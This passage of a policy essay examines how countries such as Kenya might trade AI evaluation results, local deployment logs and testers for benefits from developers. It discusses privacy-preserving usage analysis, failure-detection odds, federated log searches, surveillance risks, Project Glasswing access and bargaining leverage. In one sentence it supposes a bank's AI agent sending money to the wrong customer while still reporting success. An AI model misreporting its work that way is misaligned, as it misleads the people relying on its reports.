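Organisers can easily trace how contributions are used during a joint exercise, since they know who wrote each task and which model attempted it. Afterwards, a developer could train on the questions, and a high score would then mean little. Contributors can protect themselves by keeping some questions private and writing new ones regularly. This also gives them something to withhold if the developer stops providing the agreed benefits.

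Developers can provide access at little cost, but they can also end it easily. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that none of the research access programmes it reviewed offered long-term access that renews automatically. A contributor could train a team of evaluators and then lose access just as the next model is released.

Delaying a model evaluation to negotiate is less dangerous than delaying an incident report, because before release a week's delay mostly costs the developer sales, and no victims are waiting for a fix. But unless the law requires the test, the developer can release the model without it. Kenya would therefore do better to agree terms well before a particular launch. It could offer supervised tests of AI assistants inside its mobile-money system, and ask in return for the full Swahili results and the right to repeat the tests on each new version.

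## Local deployment telemetry as the contribution

A supervised test of a mobile-money assistant might last a few weeks, but once the assistant starts answering customers, it produces evidence every day, including of problems nobody thought to test for. Whether a country can offer this deployment telemetry in a bargain depends mainly on whose computers the logs are stored on.

### Who keeps the logs

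Most people reach a frontier model through the developer's own website, app or API, so the developer has the requests and answers wherever the user lives. When someone in Mombasa asks ChatGPT a question, the record goes to OpenAI. The Kenyan government has nothing to withhold, just as it would have no flu samples to withhold if every patient sent theirs straight to the vaccine company.

Even then, the developer doesn't see everything. Some business customers have "zero retention" agreements, which limit what the developer keeps. Others reach a model through a cloud company. PPC Land reports, for example, that Anthropic's published usage data leave out Claude models on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex. A bank that uses a model this way may have the fullest record of what its customers asked.

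The position changes when a local deployer or a national cloud runs the model on its own computers. If a Kenyan hospital group downloads an open-weight model and installs it in Nairobi, the developer can't see how the model is used, but the group's servers can keep every question and answer. The group is then much like a laboratory with the only sample of a virus. It is better placed in one respect, because its logs can't spread to other countries through infected travellers, as a virus can.

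This kind of use is growing. *The Big Picture* (2026), a report by the consultancy The Asia Group on India's AI summit that February, says that the Indian company Sarvam AI had introduced two models covering 22 Indian languages. But as with incident records, the logs belong to the deployers. A government that signs a bargain would have to persuade, pay or compel them to take part, unless it runs the cloud itself.

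An open-weight model can also run privately, on a fraudster's laptop or an ordinary phone. The Asia Group mentions models from Cohere Labs that cover more than 70 languages and run on local devices. There may be no logs of such use. The nearest comparison is a virus spreading through a district that has no laboratory. A country could still contribute by creating records, for instance by recruiting volunteers to share their phone logs. Criminals won't volunteer, so the fraud desk's file remains the better evidence of criminal use.

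A country therefore has something like a virus sample only when the model runs outside the developer's service. This limits the value of the contribution, because developers offer many of their most capable models only as a service. The logs that a country controls will often come from somewhat weaker models, and these are also the models that a developer cannot monitor or recall.

### How conversations become statistics

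Sharing raw conversations would expose patients' illnesses and companies' secrets, and no team could read millions of them, so developers have built systems that turn conversations into statistics. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the one Anthropic uses.

In Clio, an AI model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as "drafting a phone script for a call centre", and leaves out names and other private details. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses these to group the descriptions. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, a model removes any summary that still contains private information. The analyst sees the titles, the size of each group and how fast it is growing,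 without opening a conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. When they ran it on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. These are good results, but they don't mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

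OpenAI gives up detail in its published usage figures to guarantee that they would look almost the same with or without any single message. According to its technical notes from February 2026, OpenAI samples 100,000 ChatGPT messages a month from around the world, and a model sorts them into a fixed list of topics. OpenAI then adds enough random noise to the counts to provide this guarantee, a technique called differential privacy.

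Both methods protect people by hiding whatever is rare, and dangerous uses are usually rare. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and its staff can trace results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised people can see these results.

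Those safety runs have found problems that ordinary filters missed. One run found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam network, which Anthropic banned. Another run showed that Anthropic's filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Published statistics would probably not have revealed either problem, so a foreign government that receives only those statistics gets the less useful part of the system.

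### What the country figures show

The published data describe work in detail. Anthropic's brief on India covers 58,098 Indian conversations among 975,160 from around the world in mid-November 2025. India ranked second in total use but 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. Software accounted for 45.2% of India's tasks, the highest share anywhere. An earlier Anthropic report, from September 2025, found that, given the size of their working-age populations, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected and Nigeria only a fifth as much as expected. Anthropic attributes much of the pattern to income.

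OpenAI released its first country-by-country figures in August 2026. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks 144 countries by messages per person and reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese were among the fastest-growing languages on ChatGPT in June, according to Search Engine Journal. Figures like these could help a safety institute decide which languages to test next.

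Anthropic (2026) has also moved to sampling conversations every day. On 14 April, just before the American filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A system that can detect a surge in tax questions could in principle detect a surge in requests for scam scripts, if it were set up to look for them.

For now, the public categories don't do that. OpenAI's published topics have no label for fraud, dangerous answers or failed safeguards, so if the Kenyan fraudster in the earlier example asked ChatGPT for his phone script, his request would most likely count as "Writing". If OpenAI then caught him and closed his account, he would disappear from the statistics, because the method in OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, as of February 2026, excludes banned users. It also excludes deleted conversations, users who say they are under 18, and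 people who have opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

These exclusions make the figures a poor guide to danger, though they are reasonable for measuring ordinary use and several protect people who deserve it. The latest update, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), also leaves out business customers and the coding tool Codex, so it omits most hospitals, banks and ministries with paid organisational accounts.

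A further gap is opening in what developers can observe. Anthropic wrote in June that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out itself. If an AI agent at a bank sends money to the wrong customer, it may still report success in its closing message. The evidence of the mistake is in the bank's ledger, which the developer cannot access.

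### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit. The Asia Group names eleven signatories, of which seven are international (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket).

The companies made two voluntary promises. By the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, they will publish anonymised, aggregated statistics on how people use their systems. They may share these directly or through international collaborations, according to *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026). They will also work with governments and local organisations to test models in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Each company can choose its own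 tools and test methods, according to *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (IANS, 2026).

The usage promise is about the economy. The Indian ministry's description, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, lists its subjects as jobs, skills, productivity and economic transformation. It mentions reducing the risks of technological change, but not failed safeguards, misuse or dangerous abilities. This fits the summit, where safety was not a core theme, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026).

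In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Brakel complained that delegates had discussed everything from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors" but that none of it had reached the official outcome. Nolan also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who saw any commitments at all as a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

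Economic statistics have one direct use in risk monitoring, which is to supply the denominator for rates of reported harm. Forty reports of harmful medical advice imply a much higher rate if a thousand people in a country ask chatbots about medicine than if ten million do. A health ministry can count the reports but usually doesn't know how many people are asking.

The usage data published so far is hard to attribute to the commitments. OpenAI's country figures closely fit the first promise, and it updated its usage data again on 26 October, but neither the August announcement nor Anthropic's June report mentions New Delhi. Both companies had begun publishing usage data before they signed and might well have continued anyway. Nothing is late yet under the summit's terms, because the deadline is the Geneva meeting.

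The Asia Group lists a language project in which Anthropic is developing locally relevant tests with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the language promise but fear that it could become "a mere box-checking exercise". They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and let independent researchers run tests. They would not be satisfied with translated tests alone. For example, a health test written for the West and translated into an Indian language may include few questions about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India.

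### What Australia and Anthropic agreed

Six weeks later, Australia and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding. The text, which the Australian Government (2026) published on 1 April, is a statement of intent and "is not intended to have legal effect". It gives Anthropic no preference in government purchasing, grants or regulation, and commits neither side to any later arrangement.

One clause of the memorandum provides for technical exchanges with safety bodies, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, on the abilities and risks of new models. Another proposes using Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of usage reports, to study productivity and the effects of AI on mining and other natural resources, farming, health care and finance. The safety clause is much less specific than the economic one and names no dataset, test or timetable.

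In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) goes further than the text and promises to share Economic Index data with the government, pass on its findings about models' abilities and risks, and take part in joint safety evaluations. It also announced A$3 million in Claude credits for partnerships with four Australian research institutions. These public promises have some force because breaking them would be embarrassing, but Australia could not enforce them in court.

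Under this memorandum, as under the New Delhi commitments, companies share usage data with governments. Australia does not commit to supplying any logs. The two sides will look for ways to support the use of AI in the public service. If agencies there adopted Claude, they would build up their own records, such as how often staff rejected its answers, but the memorandum has no provision on sharing them.

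Neither agreement is a precedent for a country contributing telemetry. In both, usage data are closer to a benefit that the country receives, which makes sense because Anthropic and OpenAI already hold the logs for their own services and a government has little to add to them. In a bargain over locally run models, the data would have to come from the country, and the party giving them up would be a hospital or bank with less money and fewer privacy engineers than Anthropic.

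### How many sessions reveal a rare failure

How much would a hospital's logs be worth to the people monitoring a model? Suppose the model makes a particular dangerous mistake once in every 200,000 sessions. Call this probability *p*. If each session is equally likely to go wrong and the sessions are independent, the chance that *n* sessions include at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Here (1 − *p*) is the chance that a single session goes well, and (1 − *p*) raised to the power *n* is the chance that all *n* sessions do. A monitor that recognises only half of the failures has the same effect as halving *p*.

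| Sessions | Chance of catching at least one failure if the monitor recognises every failure | If it recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (Anthropic's minimum for ranking a country) | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 50,000 | 22% | 12% |
| 58,098 (Anthropic's Indian sample) | 25% | 14% |
| 600,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,200,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

Even the sample from India, the second-largest user of Claude, had only a one in four chance of containing such a failure. For a country that barely qualified for the rankings, the chance was one in a thousand. Finding nothing in a small sample is also weak reassurance, because a mistake that happens once in 17,000 sessions would still have about a 5% chance of not appearing in 50,000.

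A single case may not be enough either, because an analyst can easily dismiss it as a fluke. There is an 80% chance that 600,000 sessions contain at least two failures.

The formula also gives the value of each extra contributor. If twelve countries each supply 50,000 sessions, the first raises the chance of catching the failure from zero to 22%, and the twelfth raises it from just under 94% to 95%. If the failure is equally likely everywhere, late contributors add very little, so they have little bargaining power.

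But many of the failures that matter here are more likely in some countries than in others. If the mistake happens only when a customer asks about mobile money in Swahili, eleven countries without such customers contribute nothing, however many sessions they send, and Kenya's 50,000 sessions provide the whole 22%. Telemetry is worth most when it comes from people who use a model differently from everyone else, and a bargain that paid by the session would not reflect that extra value.

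The developer of a widely used hosted model has plenty of failures in its logs but needs help recognising them, for example from Swahili-speaking testers and fraud investigators. OpenAI reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. If each had one session a week, a mistake that occurs in one of every 200,000 sessions would happen about 5,000 times a week. But when a model runs separately in hundreds of hospitals, nobody has a comparable pool of logs, and each hospital may see the mistake once or never.

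### Asking a question where the logs are

Federated access keeps the data where they are and releases only the results. It suits telemetry better than pathogen sequences because a monitor can often act on a count without seeing any conversations.

Suppose a safety institute suspects that an open-weight model gives the wrong dose of a children's malaria drug when parents ask in Swahili. It sends the same search program to health services in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, each of which runs the model and has logs of 400,000 sessions. Each service runs the program on its own servers to search its logs. Local staff read the sessions it flags and send the institute the model version, the number of sessions searched and the number of confirmed errors.

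If the error occurs once in 200,000 sessions and the program recognises half the cases, each service has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Together they have a 95% chance, without any patient's words crossing a border.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81 in 2024. At that price, processing all 1.2 million sessions would cost less than $600. But the health services couldn't simply copy Anthropic's arrangement, because Clio uses an AI model to read the conversations, and sending them to a foreign company's model would defeat the purpose. Each service would need to run a capable model on its own machines.

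Human reviewers would cost more. If the program also flags one in every thousand harmless sessions, the three services would have to read about 1,200 false alarms to find three real errors. At five minutes each, that would take someone who knows both Swahili and medicine 100 hours.

Privacy rules also often forbid releasing a count below some minimum, because people in a very small group can be identified. With a minimum of ten, each service would have to report nothing, and the institute would conclude that the model was safe. The services could use cryptography to add up their counts before anyone saw them, but the total here is only three, which is still below the minimum. An exception for confirmed errors is probably the better answer. An outsider could learn very little about any patient from the number of times a model gave a wrong dose, as long as the report leaves out the clinic and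 the date.

Deployers also differ in which logs they keep. One bank might save every session and find four failures in 200,000. Another might save only the 2,000 sessions that led to complaints, and also find four. The second bank's failure rate looks a hundred times higher, although its assistant may be just as good. To make such figures comparable, deployers have to agree on what counts as a session, what they record and how long they keep it. Some may keep no logs, to save money or because logs could be used against them in court.

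Privacy law also makes it harder to contribute telemetry. Federated access helps with rules on sending personal data abroad, such as those in Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital may search its patients' conversations at all. Many privacy laws restrict the use of personal data for purposes other than the one they were collected for, and a patient who asked about a rash did not necessarily agree to take part in AI monitoring. A hospital would need consent or another legal basis, and might have to tell patients before searching their conversations.

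### Keeping the state out of the logs

People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. If an institute can search those conversations for medical errors, a government could use the same system to find its critics.

At present, a government that wants someone's ChatGPT conversations generally has to ask OpenAI, which can refuse. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* records 75 requests for content between July and December 2025. The company disclosed data in 62 of them, covering 84 accounts, a tiny fraction of its users. A ministry with a national store of AI logs could read such conversations without asking OpenAI or anyone else.

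Federated access avoids creating that store, which is its strongest advantage over a central database. It protects less well against a government that licenses the banks and funds the hospitals, because that government can order them to run a search. Statistics without names can still do harm. The police would know where to go if they had a count of how many people in one district asked about organising a strike. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a version of this danger, in which aggregated data reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any of its members.

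A bargain could itself increase surveillance. If a country earned more benefits by supplying more sessions, its government would have a reason to make deployers log more and delete less, and it could present this surveillance as an international duty. Paying for staff and confirmed findings instead would remove much of that incentive.

The parties could also agree on a public list of permitted searches and have an independent data-protection authority approve additions. Each deployer would keep a record of every search, and the program would not retrieve names or account numbers. A closed list makes political searches easier to spot and refuse, but it prevents the kind of open-ended exploration through which Anthropic found a spam network when nobody knew beforehand what to look for.

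The least risky way to keep some of that exploration is to leave it to the deployer. A hospital's staff already have access to its patients' records and a duty of confidentiality. They could look through unusual groups of conversations, as Anthropic's safety team does, and write incident reports on any failures they found, leaving out patients' details. This would work in a large hospital with an independent ethics board. In a country where the security services can easily get access to the servers, outside parties would do better to ask for test results and incident reports instead of logs.

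## What can be offered in return, and who has leverage

A fraud desk or hospital that supplies test results and incident reports year after year needs something in return that it values and could not easily get elsewhere. Whoever provides that benefit must also be able to withdraw it, or the arrangement becomes aid. Many proposed AI benefits fail to meet one of these conditions.

### Five kinds of benefit

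*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report by Dennis and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts AI benefits into three kinds. The first is the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. The second is access to finished systems, through an app, a programming interface or a download. The third is money, such as a share of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them.

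*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford, December 2025) divides the subject differently, into redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Redistribution corresponds to money, and technology transfer covers much of what Dennis and colleagues call resources. The third part limits what the parties may trade. A deal that gave a ministry an unrestricted hacking model would break that limit, however much monitoring the ministry did in return.

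In a bargain over monitoring, the developer can also warn contributors about new dangers, fix the failures they report, and train local people to evaluate models.

| Benefit | Cost to the giver | Can the giver exclude non-contributors? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI resources | High for chips, lower for cloud credits | Yes for cloud credits; no for published data or methods | Someone builds or runs a harmful system |
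| Access to AI systems | Low for light use, high for heavy use | Yes for hosted models; no for open-weight ones | Misuse, and dependence on a foreign company |
| Money | The agreed sum | Yes | Officials divert it, or contributors pad their reports to earn more |
| Warnings and fixes | Staff time to check and repair flaws | Only briefly for warnings, and rarely for fixes | A warning leaks to criminals before the repair is ready |
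| Training for evaluators | Trainers, travel and salaries | Yes, but nobody can take the skills back | Trained people emigrate, and a few may misuse what they learned |

Cloud credits suit a bargain better than chips because a cloud company can increase, reduce or end a contributor's credits, but it can't easily recover a chip it has shipped. Credits are of little use to a country without people who can use them, so it makes sense to combine benefits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposed a hub on India's public supercomputers that would supply credits, host multilingual models and train government teams from partner countries.

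Access to ordinary models is worth a lot to people with low incomes. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. But free versions exist, prices per use have been falling, and anyone can download an open-weight model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists developing regions' ability to study and adapt frontier AI among the advantages of open release. A developer cannot reward a contributor with something anyone can already get, so it would have to offer something scarcer, such as early access or a version with fewer restrictions.

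Money is the most flexible benefit because the recipient decides what to buy, but large transfers are politically difficult. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations' foreign aid target in 2023. They also discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. No leading company is bound by such a clause.

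Paying for monitoring would be far cheaper than sharing the profits of AI. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. If a five-person team at a fraud desk costs $150,000 a year, $35 million would pay for more than 200 such teams for a year. The comparison is rough because credits cost a company less than their face value, but a single large developer could afford sums of this size.

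Warnings are the hardest benefit to limit to contributors. When a developer repairs a hosted model, the repair protects every user, including those in countries that contributed nothing. The developer could delay a warning to non-contributors, but people would be hurt in the meantime, and some of the damage would spread. The United States shares satellite position data with other governments, including China's, because a collision in orbit endangers everyone's satellites. The same reasoning applies to many AI failures, so warnings are better shared with everyone.

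Training is easier to ration, since a course has a limited number of places, and the contributor keeps the skills even if the deal collapses. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long run technical projects to build its members' skills in nuclear energy. The usual problem is emigration. According to 2022 figures cited by Dennis and colleagues, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. A bargain that trained twenty evaluators in Nairobi might therefore also have to pay their salaries afterwards.

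Money and training thus fit a monitoring bargain best. The giver can withhold both, and neither puts a dangerous model into anyone's hands.

### Why the richer side might pay

The idea of using AI benefits to attract countries into a safety regime is older than the current deals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to groups the market serves badly. Membership could encourage countries to accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

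Rich countries have self-interested as well as altruistic reasons to offer benefits to poorer countries that take part in monitoring. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares such a deal to the Nagoya Protocol and to the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safe handling of genetically modified organisms. Rich countries have reason to pay for biosafety in poorer ones because an accident there could reach them, and AI misuse could cross borders in the same way. This is a sound reason to pay, but it is weaker for harms that stay within one country, such as a mobile-money scam that works only in Kenya.

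### Who got into Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic rationed access to a model that governments badly wanted. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 7 April, Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

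*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the British policy institute Chatham House, points out that the partners were mainly American technology companies and banks. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, and the institute published an evaluation of the model in April. Most other governments and central banks were still waiting for access. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded it after learning that the model had found flaws in systems European banks and governments rely on. No European institution could see those findings. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

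On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing, in more than 15 countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and have code that could cause catastrophic harm if successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them.

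Anthropic did not publish the list of countries. IDM, an Australian trade publication, repeats the Financial Times' list of fourteen: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. This list is shorter than Anthropic's count, so it must be incomplete, but it includes no country in Africa or Latin America. Kenya isn't on it, though it belongs to the network of AI safety institutes.

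Countries outside the project still had some protection. Most of the new members supply critical infrastructure to other countries, and Business Today (2026) names Samsung as one of them. If Samsung repairs a flaw in its phones, the repair also protects its customers in Nairobi. But a Kenyan bank that wrote its own payment software could not use the model to check it.

### How the EU's cyber agency got access

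Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was to be the first EU body in the project. The offer followed weeks of pressure, and European Commission officials had reportedly flown to San Francisco to negotiate. The two sides still had to agree on secure access. According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one question was how far the American company could reach into EU systems when European bodies used the model.

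Then a US export order interrupted foreign access in mid-June, and the EU also had to negotiate with Washington (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). ENISA began testing a newer version, Mythos 5, in September, three months after its release to selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). By then Anthropic had a still newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

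Unlike most applicants, the EU could regulate Anthropic and had another supplier. A Commission spokesperson quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. Meanwhile, OpenAI had offered the Commission its own cyber model. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA received OpenAI's latest models before Mythos 5.

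The threat of regulation probably helped to secure access, which came a month after the new powers began, but how much it helped is unknown. Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began, and the export order and the security talks could explain the delay after that. Anthropic also had its own reasons to include an agency that helps to protect European infrastructure.

### From invitation to application

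Access has become much less exclusive since then. In August Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive suggested repairs without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this is safer because a user who receives only a repair can't ask the model to write an attack. The same arrangement could suit a monitoring bargain. For example, a Kenyan bank could get its software checked without anyone in Kenya, including the government, obtaining a hacking tool.

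On 6 October the company opened an application scheme with three levels of access, and is moving Glasswing's members into one of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* opens the scheme to customers on paid plans, subject to approval. The newest version, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. A dollar of credit therefore buys about three times as much text from a better model.

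This kind of scarcity doesn't last. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. A contributor that accepted three years' access to a named model would soon have something any approved customer could buy, so it should instead ask for access to whatever model the most favoured partners are using.

Anthropic gave Glasswing's members access to the model for its defensive value, not as payment for monitoring AI risk. It chose them based on how much harm an attack on their software could do, and asked them to share lessons with one another as far as they could. The arrangement with Britain's AI Security Institute came closest to an exchange, since the institute tested the model and published the results, but its access was not presented as payment for that work in the announcements.

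One condition does resemble a trade. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* requires users, by default, to let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The customer gives up some data and gets a powerful model. But the monitoring is meant to catch customers misusing that model, a much narrower purpose than learning how AI systems fail in a country's hospitals and banks. Glasswing is good evidence that governments want scarce access enough to lobby for it, but it remains untested whether they would supply years of incident data to get it.

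### How outside options divide the gains

Leverage in a negotiation comes mostly from each side's outside option, which is what it would get without a deal. The side that would lose less without a deal gets better terms.

Suppose a developer wants Kenya to permit supervised tests inside its mobile-money system, supply local testers and report failures for several years. The full deal is worth 100 units to the two sides together. Without it, the developer can get 60 by studying its own logs and hiring testers in Kenya and neighbouring countries. Kenya can get 10 by using free models and investigating fraud on its own.

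The developer and Kenya together have 70 without a deal and 100 with one, so the deal creates a gain of 30. If they split the gain equally, each receives its outside option plus 15, which gives the developer 75 and Kenya 25.

Now suppose Tanzania offers nearly the same tests and reports. The developer can then get 85 without Kenya, so a deal with Kenya adds only 5, and Kenya ends up with 12.5. Kenya's payment has halved, even though its work is as good as before, because the developer can now get most of the value elsewhere.

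If Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda instead negotiate as a bloc and agree not to help the developer separately, the developer's outside option might fall to 30. The gain would then rise to 60, and the contributors would get 40.

| Situation | Developer's outside option | Contributor's outside option | Gain from a deal | Developer gets | Contributor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya alone | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
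| Tanzania offers a substitute | 85 | 10 | 5 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| The contributors form a bloc | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

If *V* is the value of the deal, *d* the developer's outside option and *c* the contributor's, the contributor receives:

(*V* + *c* − *d*) / 2

A contributor therefore gains half a unit for every unit it takes away from the developer's outside option or adds to its own. If a good open-weight model raised Kenya's outside option from 10 to 30, Kenya would get 35 from the original deal instead of 25. Open-weight models make ordinary access a poor reward, but they also make it easier for a country to refuse a bad offer.

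The mathematician John Nash derived the equal split in 1950 by assuming that the two sides differ only in their outside options. Real negotiators also differ in patience, and the side that needs an agreement sooner usually accepts less. A government whose citizens are losing money to a scam is in more of a hurry than a company that can release its product without an agreement.

A bloc is also fragile. If its three members divided the 40 units equally, each would get about 13. The developer could offer Tanzania 20 to make a separate deal. If Tanzania's help alone were enough to produce the full 100, the developer would keep 80 instead of 60, Tanzania would gain too, and Kenya and Uganda would be left with their outside options. Members would need a reason to refuse such offers, such as shared funding they would lose by leaving.

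### What a country could refuse to supply

If a country withholds safety data or testers, a developer can often replace them with its own logs, reports from a neighbouring country or privately hired speakers of the language. Training data may be scarcer. Dennis and colleagues describe proposals for public data trusts, which would license data to developers and collect a share of the revenue. Kenya could sell access to a public broadcaster's Swahili recordings this way, but only until it released copies that others could use.

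Market access gives a few countries strong leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suggest India as a possible champion for poorer countries because it is OpenAI's second-largest market and an important one for Google. India could plausibly ask for local evaluation teams as a condition of favourable treatment. A small, poor country has much less leverage because its people buy few subscriptions. Blocking a chatbot would also hurt its own students and businesses, and some of them would get around the block. As of January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots in China, so a developer can grow very large without access to one huge market.

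Energy and building sites give a country leverage because data centres need a great deal of electricity. A country with cheap power could ask for money, computing time or training before it lets a developer build. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have a $1 billion digital programme in Kenya, which includes an innovation laboratory in Nairobi. Before construction, a developer can choose another country, which may offer the same power with fewer conditions. The host has more leverage afterwards because the developer can't move the building, so developers ask for guarantees before they invest.

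Regulatory consent may be the most useful lever for a country without a large market, provided that the country applies it to local deployers. Kenya's central bank, for example, could refuse to let banks use an AI assistant for payments until the developer permits supervised tests. The developer would have to agree or lose those customers, even though Kenya probably can't make a developer in California test its next model in Swahili. This power covers only regulated uses, and a regulator that asks for too much will leave its banks with worse software.

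Diplomatic support includes votes in the United Nations, backing for technical standards and help with export controls. The United States needed Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to cooperate on its chip controls, because companies there make parts of the supply chain that are very hard to replace. Most governments can offer only a vote, which many others can also offer. Competition between the United States and China may strengthen a country's bargaining position, since it can ask one side for a better offer if it dislikes the other's. Wiaterek and Snoeij emphasise the disadvantage that poorer countries come under pressure to choose between the two.

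### Joining a superpower or forming a bloc

Chatham House describes two strategies for middle powers, by which it means countries with some influence but no frontier AI of their own. One is alignment, in which a country offers data, energy or preferential treatment to American or Chinese companies and hopes for advanced models and data centres in return. The institute's example is the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI's international programme offered nationwide access to its chatbot. The other is coordination, in which middle powers share information about threats, prepare joint responses to emergencies and negotiate as a bloc.

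The argument for alignment is that the next comparable advance in hacking ability will probably come from the United States or China, so a close relationship with one of them may be the only way to get access to it. Chatham House prefers coordination, since alignment does not guarantee access in a crisis and hosting data centres does little for a country's cyber defences. The export order came about nine days after Chatham House published, and it supports the institute's doubts about access, because even close American allies found that a company's promise depended on the US government.

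Others doubt that most countries have enough to bargain with under either strategy. One obstacle to agreement listed in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is that developing economies "lack structural advantages in core resource areas". Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI benefit-sharing to concentrate power further if it stays on its current course, and note that earlier schemes in health and space rarely changed who held power. They also admit that nobody has properly mapped the bargaining power poorer countries do have.

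The pessimists are right about general access to frontier AI. Ten countries that each offer something a developer can easily replace gain little by offering it together. A bloc gains leverage only if it removes the developer's substitutes, as in the East African example, or if it includes a member with a large market. Chatham House proposes that a bloc appeal to developers' interest in being trusted by customers and avoiding system-wide disruption. Those interests might persuade a developer to cooperate, but a small country cannot withhold customers' trust or system-wide stability.

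The pessimists' argument is weaker for a narrow monitoring deal. Only Kenya can permit tests in its payment system, even if it can't match a developer's computing power. In return, it could ask for a few salaries, the full Swahili results and a named engineer who answers its reports, rather than a share of the AI industry's profits. The developer would give up little by agreeing, so even modest leverage might be enough.

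Coalitions could also form around a particular need. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends separate groups for computing, skills and trade instead of the usual division into North and South. For monitoring, a natural group would be countries that share a language and a payment system, since they can use each other's results and, by bargaining together, stop the other side from replacing one of them with another.

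### Is it credible to withhold safety data?

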